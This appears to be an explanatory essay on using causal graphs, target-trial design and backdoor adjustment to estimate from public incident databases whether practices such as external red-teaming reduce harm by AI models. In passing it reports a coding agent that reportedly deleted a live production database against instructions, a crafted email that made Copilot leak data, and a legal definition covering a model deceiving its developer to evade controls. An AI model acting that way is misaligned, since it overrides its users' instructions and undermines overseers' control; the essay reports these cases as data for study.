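# Estimating from public records whether safety practices reduce harm by AI models: causal graphs and backdoor adjustment

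## What is a causal graph, and why use one on AI safety records?

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed the theory in the 1980s and 1990s. Epidemiologists and social scientists now use these graphs to judge, from records of what people happened to do, whether a treatment or policy works. The main accounts of the method are Pearl's paper *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995) and his book *Causality* (second edition 2009).

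The treatments here are *safety practices*, which are things AI developers do to prevent harm by their models. One example is external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model before release to find its weaknesses. An *incident* is an event in which a deployed AI model contributes to harm, whether or not anyone writes it down. *Recorded incidents* are those that appear in a public database or an official report. With a causal graph and enough records, one could in principle estimate how much harm a practice prevents, but nobody seems to have published such an estimate for AI models yet.

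Comparing the number of safety practices and recorded incidents across developers may well make the practices appear to increase harm, even if they reduce it. A developer with many safety practices may also have many recorded incidents, perhaps more than a careless rival with no practices.

One possibility is that the practice does harm. Of the three possibilities, only this one would be a reason to drop the practice. A red team that publishes its findings may show attackers how to misuse a model, and a clean result may lead managers to release a model they would otherwise have held back. A second possibility is that something else causes both the practice and the harm. A large company has the money for outside testers, and it may also have hundreds of millions of users, so more can go wrong. Past trouble can also cause both, since a developer that has had a bad year may hire a red team and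 then have another bad year. The third possibility is that there is no extra harm and the records are just fuller. Journalists watch large developers closely, and a developer that tests carefully before release may also look for harm afterwards and report it. The *recording probability*, the chance that an incident is recorded if it happens, would then differ between developers.

More data of the same kind will not decide the matter. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) shows why by telling two stories about the same figures. In the first, half of 700 patients chose to take a drug. Among men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it; among women, 73% recovered with it and 69% without it. Yet over the whole group, 78% of those who took the drug recovered, against 83% of those who didn't, because women took the drug far more often and were less likely to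 recover with or without it. In this story, the figures for each sex are the right ones to use, and the drug works.

The book then keeps every count but changes the labels. The "drug" and "no drug" columns trade places, and the rows become patients with low and high blood pressure after treatment. Here the drug works by lowering blood pressure, but it is also somewhat toxic. Splitting the patients by blood pressure hides the benefit and leaves only the toxic effect, so the analyst should now trust the totals. An analyst can't distinguish the two cases from the counts alone and has to know what causes what. A causal graph records that knowledge.

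### Seeing and doing

Let A = 1 for a model that went through red-teaming and A = 0 for one that did not, and let Y = 1 for a model that contributes to an incident. With good records, we could estimate P(Y = 1 | A = 1), the share of the models developers chose to red-team that contributed to an incident. A policy-maker instead wants to know P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)), the share that would contribute to an incident if every model went through red-teaming, whatever its developer would have chosen.

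Pearl pointed out in 1995 that ordinary probability notation does not distinguish between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. He wrote set(x) for setting the variable, which is now usually written do(x).

Fires and fire fighters increase together, and Pearl and colleagues ask readers why it is wrong to conclude that cutting the number of fire fighters would prevent fires. If developers call in red teams when they expect trouble, it would be wrong in much the same way to conclude that giving up red-teaming would prevent incidents.

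### From equations to a graph

The precise meaning of do(A) comes from a *structural causal model*. This is a set of equations, one for each variable, and each equation gives its variable as a function of its direct causes and a disturbance. The disturbance is a catch-all for everything else that affects the variable, and the disturbances of different variables are independent of one another. Nobody needs to know the shape of the functions. A small model for red-teaming might look like this:

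- S = f₁(e₁). Scale, the size of the deployment, depends on matters outside the model.
- A = f₂(S, e₂). Whether a developer uses red-teaming depends on scale.
- F = f₃(A, e₃). The flaws that the developer fixes before release depend on whether a red team went looking for them.
- Y = f₄(F, S, e₄). Incidents depend on the fixes and on scale.

The graph has an arrow to each variable from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation, and it leaves out the disturbances. Its arrows are S → A, A → F, F → Y and S → Y. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, so this is a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG. AI incidents also prompt developers to adopt practices, which then affect incidents. A DAG can represent this feedback without a loop by using separate variables for each year, so that incidents in one year affect the next year's practices, and those affect the incidents that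 follow.

The right-hand side of each equation determines the left-hand side, and not the other way around, which lets us represent an intervention. To work out do(A = 1), we replace the equation A = f₂(S, e₂) with A = 1 and leave every other equation unchanged. This removes the arrow from S to A in the graph. Pearl traces the idea of "wiping out" an equation to the econometricians Strotz and Wold, who proposed it in 1960.

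In the example, the deletion changes which deployments the incident rate covers. If large developers hire the red teams, the models with A = 1 in the records are mostly large deployments, and their incident rate partly reflects their size. Under do(A = 1), every model is red-teamed, so the rate covers large and small deployments in their usual proportions. The two rates would be equal if a coin toss had decided which models to red-team, because A would then be unrelated to the other causes of Y.

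When we delete the equation, we also assume that the other equations stay the same. That assumption may fail for AI. A red team that a regulator forces on a reluctant developer may get less access than one the developer invited, and the developer may ignore more of what it finds. In that case f₃ changes along with A, and records of voluntary red-teaming are a poor guide to the effects of compulsory red-teaming.

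### Chains, forks and colliders

A *path* is any route along the arrows from one variable to another, whichever way the arrows point. At each variable in the middle of a path, the arrows form a chain, a fork or a collider.

In the chain A → F → Y, red-teaming (A) leads to fixes (F), which prevent incidents (Y), so A and Y vary together because A affects Y. F is a *mediator*, a variable through which the practice affects incidents. An analyst who compares only models with equally many fixes makes the same mistake as splitting the patients by blood pressure, because the comparison removes the association that the study set out to measure.

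In the fork A ← S → Y, model scale (S) is a *confounder*, a common cause of red-teaming (A) and incidents (Y). It makes A and Y vary together even if red-teaming has no effect on incidents. Here, comparing models of the same scale corrects for this.

A collider, the least intuitive of the patterns, is a common effect of two variables. Suppose a regulator opens an inquiry (I) into every model that skipped red-teaming and every model that contributed to an incident. Red-teaming (A) and incidents (Y) then both affect whether a model comes under inquiry, so the graph is A → I ← Y. A collider creates no association between its causes unless the analyst selects on it, for example by studying only models under inquiry. Suppose also that red-teaming is useless, so that one model in five has an incident with or without it. Among the models under inquiry, one in five of those that skipped red-teaming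 will have had an incident, but all of the red-teamed ones will, because a red-teamed model comes under inquiry only if it has an incident. Red-teaming will therefore appear to make incidents much more likely, even though it has no effect.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Pearl's survey *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) gives the simpler example of two independent coin tosses, which become dependent for anyone who has heard that at least one came up tails. Greenland and Pearl (2017) note in *Causal Diagrams* that analysts can never avoid one kind of selection, because they see only the cases that got into their data. This selection is an obvious worry for databases that depend on disclosure.

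The rule that covers all of this is *d-separation*, where the d stands for "directional". Take a set Z of variables that the analyst holds fixed, by comparing only cases with equal values. Z blocks a path if either of these conditions holds:

- Z contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there.
- The path has a collider, and Z contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it.

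If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in any data the model could produce. The words "not a collider there" are needed because a variable can be a collider on one path but not on another. For example, Y is a collider on F → Y ← S but an end point of all the paths discussed so far.

Adding the inquiry to the small model gives three paths between red-teaming and incidents. What the analyst holds fixed determines which of them are open.

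| Held fixed | Open paths between A and Y | What the association reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A → F → Y and A ← S → Y | The effect of red-teaming, mixed with scale |
| S | A → F → Y | The effect of red-teaming |
| S and F | None | Nothing, since the effect is gone too |
| S and I | A → F → Y and A → I ← Y | The effect, mixed with a false association from selection |

The useful comparison holds only scale fixed, and backdoor adjustment is the procedure for calculating it. As Greenland and Pearl note, an open path can produce an association but doesn't always, because the effects of two paths can cancel out. If red-teaming prevented about as many incidents as the larger scale of red-teamed models added, the raw records would show no association between red-teaming and incidents, even though red-teaming worked.

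### What the missing arrows assume

The arrow S → Y means that scale may raise or lower incidents by any amount. Omitting the arrow is a much stronger claim, because it means that the direct effect is exactly zero. Pearl called such omissions "negative causal assertions", and they are a graph's main assumptions.

The small graph has no direct arrow from red-teaming (A) to incidents (Y), so it assumes that red-teaming affects incidents only through the fixes. This rules out the possibility that published findings help attackers. An analyst who thinks they might has to add the arrow. Adding it creates no difficulty here, because comparing AI models of equal scale would then capture the whole effect of red-teaming, good and bad.

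The other strong claim, which is harder to see, is that the disturbances e₂ and e₄ are independent, so nothing except scale affects both the decision to red-team and the incidents. Yet a developer that cares about harm may hire a red team and also release its models more slowly, watch them more closely and turn away risky customers. This *attention to safety*, L, would be an unmeasured common cause, with arrows to both A and Y. Holding scale fixed would leave the path A ← L → Y open, and the estimated effect of red-teaming would include the effects of the other precautions that careful developers take.

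Pearl stresses in his survey that a larger sample does not make an estimate less sensitive to a wrong causal assumption. A whole graph often has some implications that data can contradict, but observational data alone usually cannot confirm its individual assumptions. In the discussion printed with the 1995 paper, the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote that epidemiologists are so cautious about calling a risk factor a cause precisely because they doubt that all common causes have been observed. Cox and Wermuth thought this caution wise. It is probably even more important when studying AI developers, because outsiders can rarely see their internal decisions.

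Pearl answers that every causal conclusion from observational records rests on such assumptions, and that a graph at least lets others see and criticize them. That seems right, since someone who simply compares incident counts also assumes there is no fork, but doesn't show that assumption in a graph. When experts disagree about the arrows, Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, advises researchers to publish several graphs and run a separate analysis for each one that permits an estimate. This seems to be the minimum needed for AI incidents, where even the main arrows are guesses.

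### Potential outcomes

Many statisticians describe cause and effect without graphs, using the *potential outcomes* that Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin introduced. Each model has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if it is red-teamed and Y(0) if it is not. The effect of red-teaming on a single model is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each model either went through red-teaming or did not. Researchers therefore try to estimate the average effect over many models, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

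The languages of potential outcomes and causal graphs are compatible, since the probability that Y(1) = 1 is the same quantity as P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)). They differ in how an analyst states the assumptions. In the language of potential outcomes, the analyst must assume that among models with the same values of the measured variables, the potential outcomes are independent of whether the developer used red-teaming. Pearl argues that even experienced researchers find such a statement hard to judge. A graph lets the analyst ask instead whether a path such as A ← L → Y is still open after adjusting for those variables, and someone who knows how AI companies work can at least have an opinion on that. Pearl regards potential outcomes as a special case of his own theory. Bulbulia uses potential outcomes to define the effect and a graph to check whether the measured variables are enough to estimate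 it.

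## Which effect is to be estimated, and what records exist?

Defining the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) requires deciding what counts as one model, what counts as red-teaming, which harms Y includes and how long to track them. The same red-teaming could reduce harm under one set of definitions and increase it under another.

### The experiment one would have run

Epidemiologists often make such choices by describing an experiment. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, advise researchers to write down the protocol of the randomized trial that would have answered their question, the *target trial*, and then to imitate each part of it with the records they have. In their example, the trial tests whether hormone therapy causes breast cancer, and the records are health care claims. The protocol has seven parts. For external red-teaming it might look like this:

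| Part of the protocol | The trial one would like to run | What an analyst can do with records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Language models that have finished training, that developers plan to release within six months, and that no outsider has attacked yet | Include only models that reached release |
| Strategies | Give an outside red team at least four weeks with the model before release, or rely on internal testing alone | Sort models by what their developers report |
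| Assignment | A lottery | Compare models that are alike on the common causes of red-teaming and incidents |
| Follow-up | 18 months from the lottery | 12 months from release |
| Outcome | At least one incident, in the judgement of people who don't know which models had a red team | At least one recorded incident |
| Causal contrast | The effect of the assignment, and the effect of a completed test | The effect of starting a test, if the records show that one started |
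| Analysis | Subtract the share of models with an incident in one group from the share in the other | Do the same after adjusting for common causes |

The unit here is a *release*, one version of a model that becomes public on one date. The word "model" would be ambiguous, because a chatbot can keep its name while the model behind it changes. The developer would be a natural unit for company-wide practices, but there are few large developers, so the sample would be tiny. With releases as units, a company with ten releases enters the trial ten times. Hernán and Robins allow repeated entry for a woman who meets their entry criteria at many different ages, as long as the analyst corrects the usual variance estimate. The correction is needed here because ten releases from one company provide less information than ten releases from ten companies.

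We chose a comparison group that does internal testing because, as Hernán and Robins warn, confounding may be especially serious when a study compares a treatment with no treatment. A developer that does no testing probably differs from one that hires a red team in many other ways too.

The start date causes more trouble. In *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016) state that a unit should become eligible, receive its treatment strategy and begin follow-up at the same moment. External red-teaming breaks this rule because it happens before release, and the public records begin at release. Some models are never released, perhaps because of what the red team found.

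Suppose, for example, that 20 of every 100 models would have an incident if released, and that red-team reports lead developers to shelve ten of every 100. If developers can't tell which models are dangerous and shelve ten at random, about two of the ten would have had an incident. In the target trial, red-teaming would therefore lower the incident rate from 20% to 18%. An analyst who sees only released models would find incidents in 18 of 90, which is still 20%, and would conclude that red-teaming does nothing. An analyst who doesn't want to credit red-teaming with harm it prevents just by keeping models off the market is asking about a different effect, and should state that in the study.

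Testing after release introduces another error, *immortal time bias*. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues describe a study that counts patients as aspirin users only if they fill three prescriptions during follow-up. If that takes a year, nobody in the aspirin group can die in the first year, and aspirin appears to save lives even if it has no effect. Now suppose that 100 developers each release one model, plan to test it every four months, and withdraw it after its first incident. The tests have no effect on incidents. Ten models have an incident in the first year, before their third test, and ten more have one in the second year. An analyst who defines "regularly tested" as three tests will find incidents in 10 of 90 regularly tested models (11%) and in all ten of the others. The analyst can avoid this error by classifying each model according to the testing schedule its developer had started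 on the first day of follow-up.

*The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) restates the method as two steps, specifying the trial and then emulating it. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* (Vart, 2026) objects to the word "emulation" because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. The objection is fair, since writing the protocol helps prevent errors like the two above but does not remove confounding by an unmeasured common cause such as attention to safety (L).

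### Total incidents or incidents per use

A practice can raise the total number of incidents while making each use safer. Suppose that without external red-teaming, a chatbot would have one billion conversations in its first year and contribute to 20 incidents. With red-teaming, hospitals and banks would trust it more, so it would have two billion conversations and contribute to 30 incidents. Red-teaming would then raise the total by half but lower the rate from 20 to 15 incidents per billion conversations.

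If N is the number of incidents and V the number of uses, the effect on the total is E[N | do(A = 1)] − E[N | do(A = 0)], which is 10 in this example. The effect on the rate comes from comparing E[N | do(A = a)] / E[V | do(A = a)] for a = 1 and a = 0. A hospital choosing between chatbots should care about the rate. A regulator who wants fewer people harmed should probably look at the total first, though the extra billion conversations presumably had some benefits too.

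The protocol's yes-or-no outcome behaves more like the total. It is also uninformative for the most popular models, because nearly all of them will have at least one incident in a year with or without a red team. For those models, an analyst needs to count incidents or restrict the outcome to severe harm.

### Why "has a safety framework" is too vague

Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how they will assess and limit dangerous capabilities. Setting A = 1 for every developer that has one would group together different practices, because a framework may commit the company to halting a release when a test goes badly or may only state good intentions.

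VanderWeele and Hernán work out what an analyst can estimate when a treatment comes in several versions, including when the analyst has reduced a more detailed variable to yes or no. The overall effect can still be meaningful, but it depends on the mix of versions. Suppose strong safety frameworks halve incidents, weak ones do nothing, and adopters are split evenly between the two. If the adopters are otherwise alike, having a framework reduces incidents by a quarter on average. Making frameworks compulsory may not reduce incidents further, because companies that write one only to comply will tend to write a weak one.

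Pearl is less strict about vague causes, and in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* he objects to the slogan "no causation without manipulation". He counts a variable as a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can say how to change it, so sex is a cause of height. He may well be right about what a cause is, but a regulator still has to require a particular version of a practice, and an estimate for an unknown mixture of versions doesn't show which one to choose. External red-teaming has different versions too, which is why the protocol above specifies at least four weeks of access. It could also specify what kind of access the team gets and whether anyone must act on its findings.

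### What counts as an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm has to occur. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to harm, such as injury, damage to property or violations of rights. The EU AI Act's narrower category of "serious incident" also requires harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection, accepts alleged harms and near misses. AIAAIC, another public collection, includes events that could have caused harm. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which use the same definition, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as a "critical safety incident" before anyone is hurt, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

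A study of red-teaming should count harms and near misses separately. If red-teaming leads to a safeguard that stops attacks at the last moment, harms become near misses, and their combined count will not change.

The outcome should also exclude harms that the practice could not affect. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, list AIAAIC entries about Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images and OpenAI taking YouTube material to train GPT-4. Testing a finished model by attacking it would not have prevented either. The analyst should choose the relevant harms before looking at the results, because afterward it would be easy to keep only the categories that happened to fall.

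It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems how to count a recurring failure and how to count harm that one model causes to many people. The AIID counts a continuous episode as a single incident. Suppose a flaw leads a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice to 1,000 people, and red-teaming would have cut this to 100. If the press would cover the episode in both cases, the database would list one incident in both, and the data would not show the 90% reduction in harm.

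### The incident databases

Anyone can submit an incident to the AIID or AIAAIC, and editors review submissions before publishing them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead groups news reports about the same event. These three sources don't depend on developers to report their own failures, but they miss incidents that nobody publicizes.

Agarwal and Nene compared the data fields of the AIID and AIAAIC in 2024. Both databases have fields for the developer, the deployer (the organization that put the system to use) and the date of occurrence. Only AIAAIC has a field for the name of the system, and neither has one for the model version.

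For data on severity, an analyst could use the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language-model pipeline to classify 1,600 incidents from the AIID by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The Initiative has spot-checked the results but not yet completed a systematic validation, so a study that depends on severity should have people recheck at least a sample.

The largest merged collection is DISC, which Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) built for *Whose Risks Count?*, a study of whether companies disclose AI risks to investors. It contains 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. About two thirds (6,129) come from the OECD monitor, and the rest from the AIID and AIAAIC. The team first joined records that shared an AIID number or a news article, then used a language model to remove OECD events in which no harm had occurred or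 AI had played no part. Next, they grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to identify which ones described the same incident. They instructed the model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because wrongly merging two incidents erases one of them, which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

This caution makes sense for a catalogue but could distort a comparison of practices. Duplicates are most likely when many outlets cover the same event. Those events will often involve the largest developers, which may also be the ones that hire red teams.

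Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled each incident from its record and the linked articles, and gave a supporting quotation for every label. On 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. The two models agreed well on who provided the system (0.86–0.92) and less well on who deployed it (0.66–0.84). The provider matters more for a study of developers' practices.

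The dates are worse, because Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. For the others they used the date in the database. Where they had both dates, the database date was later by a median of 117 days, and for a quarter of these incidents by 485 days or more, which is longer than the protocol's one-year follow-up. If a developer begins red-teaming with its second model, and harm by the first model reaches the databases four months late, an analyst may attribute it to the second.

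### Disclosures are not failure rates

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools, for example by running code or sending email. Its 487 records cover events disclosed from 2022 to September 2026 and come from merging duplicates among 602 candidates found in 17 kinds of source. One curator made or settled the labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, checked all of them.

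Not every record in this registry involves harm. In one from July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database despite repeated instructions to make no changes. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have been harmed. Kumar and colleagues code the first as realized harm and the second as a demonstration. Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realized harm. Among the 285 that came from responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, five do.

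Many of those 285 records come from outsiders attacking AI systems, which is roughly what external red-teaming is. Counting every record as an incident would count red-teaming as its own bad outcome. The analyst has to keep only records of realized harm, and even then a company that invites scrutiny may appear more often.

Kumar and colleagues state that the registry cannot support estimates of failure rates or causal effects, because it has neither deployment denominators nor counterfactual systems. A deployment denominator is the number of agents in use, or of tasks they carried out, including the tasks that went well. Counterfactual systems are comparable systems without the feature under study. Without these, comparisons between records can mislead. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, realized harm makes up 8% of the records for simple assistants and 54% for fully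 autonomous agents. This difference may reflect the types of records in each group rather than an effect of autonomy. Most of the assistant records are responsible disclosures, where harm is rare, whereas more than half of the autonomous ones are attacks in the wild or safety failures, where harm is common.

The other databases lack denominators too, since a model that never contributed to an incident doesn't appear in them. A study therefore has to begin with a list of releases and look up incidents for each. Beginning with incidents and checking which of the models had a red team would select on the outcome.

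### Records of practices and scale

Evidence on A has to come mostly from what developers publish. The usual documents are *model cards*, which describe a model's uses, limits and risks, and the longer *system cards* that some companies issue with a major release. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as of July 2024. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had copied the text from a set of 2,672 cards. A risk section is therefore poor evidence that anybody tested the model. An earlier analysis of 32,000 cards, cited in *RiskRAG*, found a section on risks and limitations in 17% of all cards but 39% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. Documentation increases with popularity, so a variable based on these cards will also reflect some of the effect of scale.

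If a card does not mention external red-teaming, the developer may have skipped it or just not reported it. The agent registry has the same problem, since the sources for 390 of its 487 records don't mention safeguards. Kumar and colleagues code safeguards in those records as unknown rather than absent. A study of red-teaming should do the same, although it may then lose most of its comparison group.

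The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index are two further sources. If an index grades companies, every model a company releases in a given year gets the same value of A, so the analyst can't distinguish a red-teamed release from a rushed one by the same company. A total score is also as vague a cause as "has a safety framework", so the analyst would do better to use the individual items. A transparency score measures disclosure, which probably also affects whether incidents become public.

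DISC includes 18,229 company filings with the US securities regulator. These record which AI risks a company names to its investors, but not what it does about them. They also leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues link to more incidents than any company in the filings except Alphabet.

Scale (S) needs two measures, training compute (C) and expected use at release (U). The research group Epoch AI's data on AI models are the natural starting point for compute and the list of releases. For use, an analyst has little besides the user numbers that companies choose to announce. These come after release, when red-teaming may already have affected how many people use the model, so they are a poor substitute for what the developer expected beforehand.

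### Linking an incident to a model version

Even with all these records, the analyst must decide which release was responsible for each incident. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The DISC record lists Google as the provider and uses the database's date for the incident, 13 November, but has no field for the version of Gemini the student was using. If the chatbot ran on a single version at the time, the date might identify it, but recorded dates are often late, and a company may offer several versions at once.

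The link is harder to make when one company's model runs inside another company's product. DISC has a separate field for the model's "upstream provider", because the product in the headline is not always the part that failed. Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers can change a system's behaviour without notifying the companies that deploy it, so even the deployer may not know which version caused the harm.

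Linking incidents to particular models is hardest for deliberate misuse, which red-teamers try especially hard to anticipate. Malicious use accounts for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents in DISC, and in 1,706 of these the sources name no provider or deployer. Dropping those 1,706 would remove nearly half of the misuse that red-teaming might have prevented. An analyst could keep some incidents by using the developer as the unit of analysis, but the sample would be much smaller, and incidents with no named company would still be lost.

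| Variable | Where to look | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Releases to compare | Epoch AI's data on models | Models that developers shelved before release |
| External red-teaming (A) and its start date | System cards and model cards | A way to tell "not done" from "not mentioned"; how long the test lasted and what the developer changed afterwards |
| Company-wide practices | Foundation Model Transparency Index; AI Safety Index | Differences between models from the same company |
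| Incidents (Y) | AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, merged in DISC | Incidents that nobody recorded; the number of people harmed in each episode |
| Severity of harm | MIT tracker | A systematic validation of the labels |
| Failures of AI agents | Agent Incident Registry | The number of agents in use; the safeguards in 390 of 487 records |
| Date of harm | DISC | The start of the harm for 4,725 of 9,001 incidents |
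| Model version responsible | News articles behind each record | A version field in the AIID, AIAAIC or DISC; any named company in 1,706 misuse incidents |
| Training compute (C) | Epoch AI's data on models | Figures that developers keep secret |
| Expected use at release (U) | User numbers that companies announce | Developers' own forecasts; separate figures for each version |
| Attention to safety (L) | No direct record | The variable itself |

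## How does backdoor adjustment turn records into an estimate?

Backdoor adjustment compares models that are alike on a suitable set of variables, then averages the results over all models. Even perfect records would need it, because developers choose which models to red-team. The *backdoor criterion*, from Pearl's 1995 paper, defines which sets of variables are suitable. For the effect of a safety practice (A) on incidents (Y), a set must meet two conditions:

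- No variable in the set is an effect of A, whether direct or indirect.
- Together, the variables block every path between A and Y that has an arrow pointing into A.

Pearl described these paths as entering A through the back door. The arrow into A comes from a cause of the practice, so the association the path carries can't be an effect of the practice. In the small graph for red-teaming, the only backdoor path is A ← S → Y, and holding scale (S) fixed blocks it.

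If scale meets both conditions, this *adjustment formula* gives the effect:

P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σₛ P(Y | A = a, S = s) P(S = s)

The sum runs over the values of S. With several adjustment variables, s stands for a combination of their values, such as "large, medical, released in 2025". The left side is the incident rate if every model had A = a. Nobody has observed that rate, but every term on the right side can be calculated from records.

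The derivation takes three steps, which follow Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, with small changes:

1. Split the incident rate by scale: P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σₛ P(Y | do(A = a), S = s) P(S = s | do(A = a)). This holds for any probabilities.
2. Replace P(S = s | do(A = a)) with P(S = s). Imposing red-teaming doesn't change how many deployments are large, because scale is not an effect of red-teaming. This step needs the first condition.
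3. Replace P(Y | do(A = a), S = s) with P(Y | A = a, S = s). Among models of equal scale, no backdoor path is open, so models whose developers chose red-teaming have the same incident rate as models on which somebody imposed it. This step needs the second condition.

### An invented data set of 200 models

Suppose there are 200 models, half of them large deployments and half small, and every incident reaches the records. All the numbers are invented.

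| Deployment | Practice | Models | Models with an incident | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Large | No | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Small | Yes | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Small | No | 80 | 8 | 10% |

The raw comparison doesn't adjust for scale. Of the 100 models with the practice, 32 + 1 = 33 had an incident, compared with 12 + 8 = 20 of the 100 without it. The practice seems to raise the risk by 13 percentage points, even though it is associated with lower risk among both large and small deployments.

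Backdoor adjustment takes the four risks from the table and weights them by the share of large and small deployments among all 200 models, which is one half each:

- With the practice everywhere: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%.
- With the practice nowhere: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

The practice therefore reduces the risk by 12.5 points. Subtracting first and then averaging gives the same answer, since the practice lowers the risk by 20 points in large deployments and 5 points in small ones.

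The raw comparison uses the same four risks with different weights. Large deployments make up 80% of the models with the practice, so the harm rate for models with the practice is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. They make up only 20% of the models without it, so the rate for those models is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. The raw comparison weights the risks by P(S = s | A = a) instead of the P(S = s) used in the adjustment formula.

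The 12.5 points are the difference in risk between no models using the practice and all of them using it, and most real decisions involve a smaller change. In this invented data set, 53 models had an incident. If nobody had used the practice, the expected number would have been 70, so the practice has already prevented 17. Extending it to the 100 models that lack it would bring the number down to 45, preventing another eight. These models would benefit less than the first 100 because most of them are small. A regulator could also require the practice for large deployments only. If no small deployment used it, the overall risk would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, so the rule would lower the risk by ten of the possible 12.5 points while covering half the models.

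Backdoor adjustment treats the records as if a lottery had assigned the practice, with an 80% chance for large deployments and a 20% chance for small ones. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls such a lottery a conditionally randomized experiment. In its example of 20 patients, heart transplants are randomly assigned to 75% of the critically ill and 50% of the rest. The transplants make no difference, since two thirds of the critically ill die with or without one, as do a quarter of the rest. Yet seven of the 13 transplant patients die, compared with three of the seven others, so transplants appear to raise the risk of death by about a quarter. This happens because the critically ill were more likely to receive one.

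The investigators know what the patients' coins depended on, but an analyst studying AI models has to assume that nothing else relevant to incidents affected the choice to use the practice. If the 20 large deployments without the practice belonged to unusually reckless companies, their 60% risk would be a poor estimate of the risk the other 80 would have faced without it.

### Choosing variables for real records

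A realistic graph includes common causes other than scale. The arrows below are judgements about how AI companies work, and another analyst could reasonably draw them differently.

| Variable | Assumed arrows | Adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (C) | To the practice, expected use and incidents | Yes |
| Expected use at release (U) | To the practice and incidents | Yes, using a forecast from before the practice began |
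| Sector, such as medicine or finance | To the practice, expected use and incidents | Yes, using the planned sector |
| Release date | To compute, expected use, the practice and incidents | Yes |
| Open or closed weights | The plan affects the practice and incidents; the practice may affect the final choice | Yes for the plan, no for the final choice |
| Attention to safety (L) | To the practice, incidents and earlier incidents | It should be in the set, but nobody has measured it |
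| Earlier incidents | To the practice and later incidents | Yes, if they came before the decision about the practice |

The set includes both compute and expected use because they probably cause incidents in different ways. A model with more compute may be able to help with more dangerous tasks, and a model with more users has more occasions to go wrong. Adjusting for only one of them could leave a path such as A ← C → Y open. If compute affected incidents only through expected use, adjusting for expected use would also block the backdoor paths through compute. The criterion requires only enough variables to block the backdoor paths, not every cause of the practice. A rough measure of scale blocks these paths only in part.

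Release date matters because red-teaming has probably become more common over time, while models have become more capable and gained users. An analyst who didn't adjust for release date would partly be comparing new models with old ones.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, so open weights may raise the risk of misuse. They may also affect the decision to red-team, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A plan to publish the weights may therefore be a common cause of red-teaming and incidents. But a red team may also find something that persuades the developer to keep the weights closed. The final choice is then a mediator, and if the analyst adjusts for it, the estimate will leave out one way that red-teaming prevents harm. The same applies to sector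 and use. If a bad test result leads a company to stay out of hospitals, the final sector is partly an effect of the test, so the analyst needs to adjust for the sector the company planned before the test.

Attention to safety is the weak point of the graph because, while A ← L → Y is open, no set made up only of the other variables in the table meets the backdoor criterion. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) describes a partial solution, which is to control for a variable that lies on the backdoor path, even if it isn't a common cause. If attention to safety affected the decision to red-team only through the size of the safety budget, adjusting for the budget would block the path. But managers who care about safety presumably do more than approve a budget, and adjusting for the budget would not block any direct influence on the decision.

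Adjusting for more common causes does not always bring the estimate closer to the truth. Scale makes red-teaming look worse than it is, and attention to safety probably makes it look better. If each shifts the raw comparison by ten points, the two errors cancel and the raw comparison happens to be right. Adjusting for scale alone would then leave the second error in place and make red-teaming look ten points better than it is.

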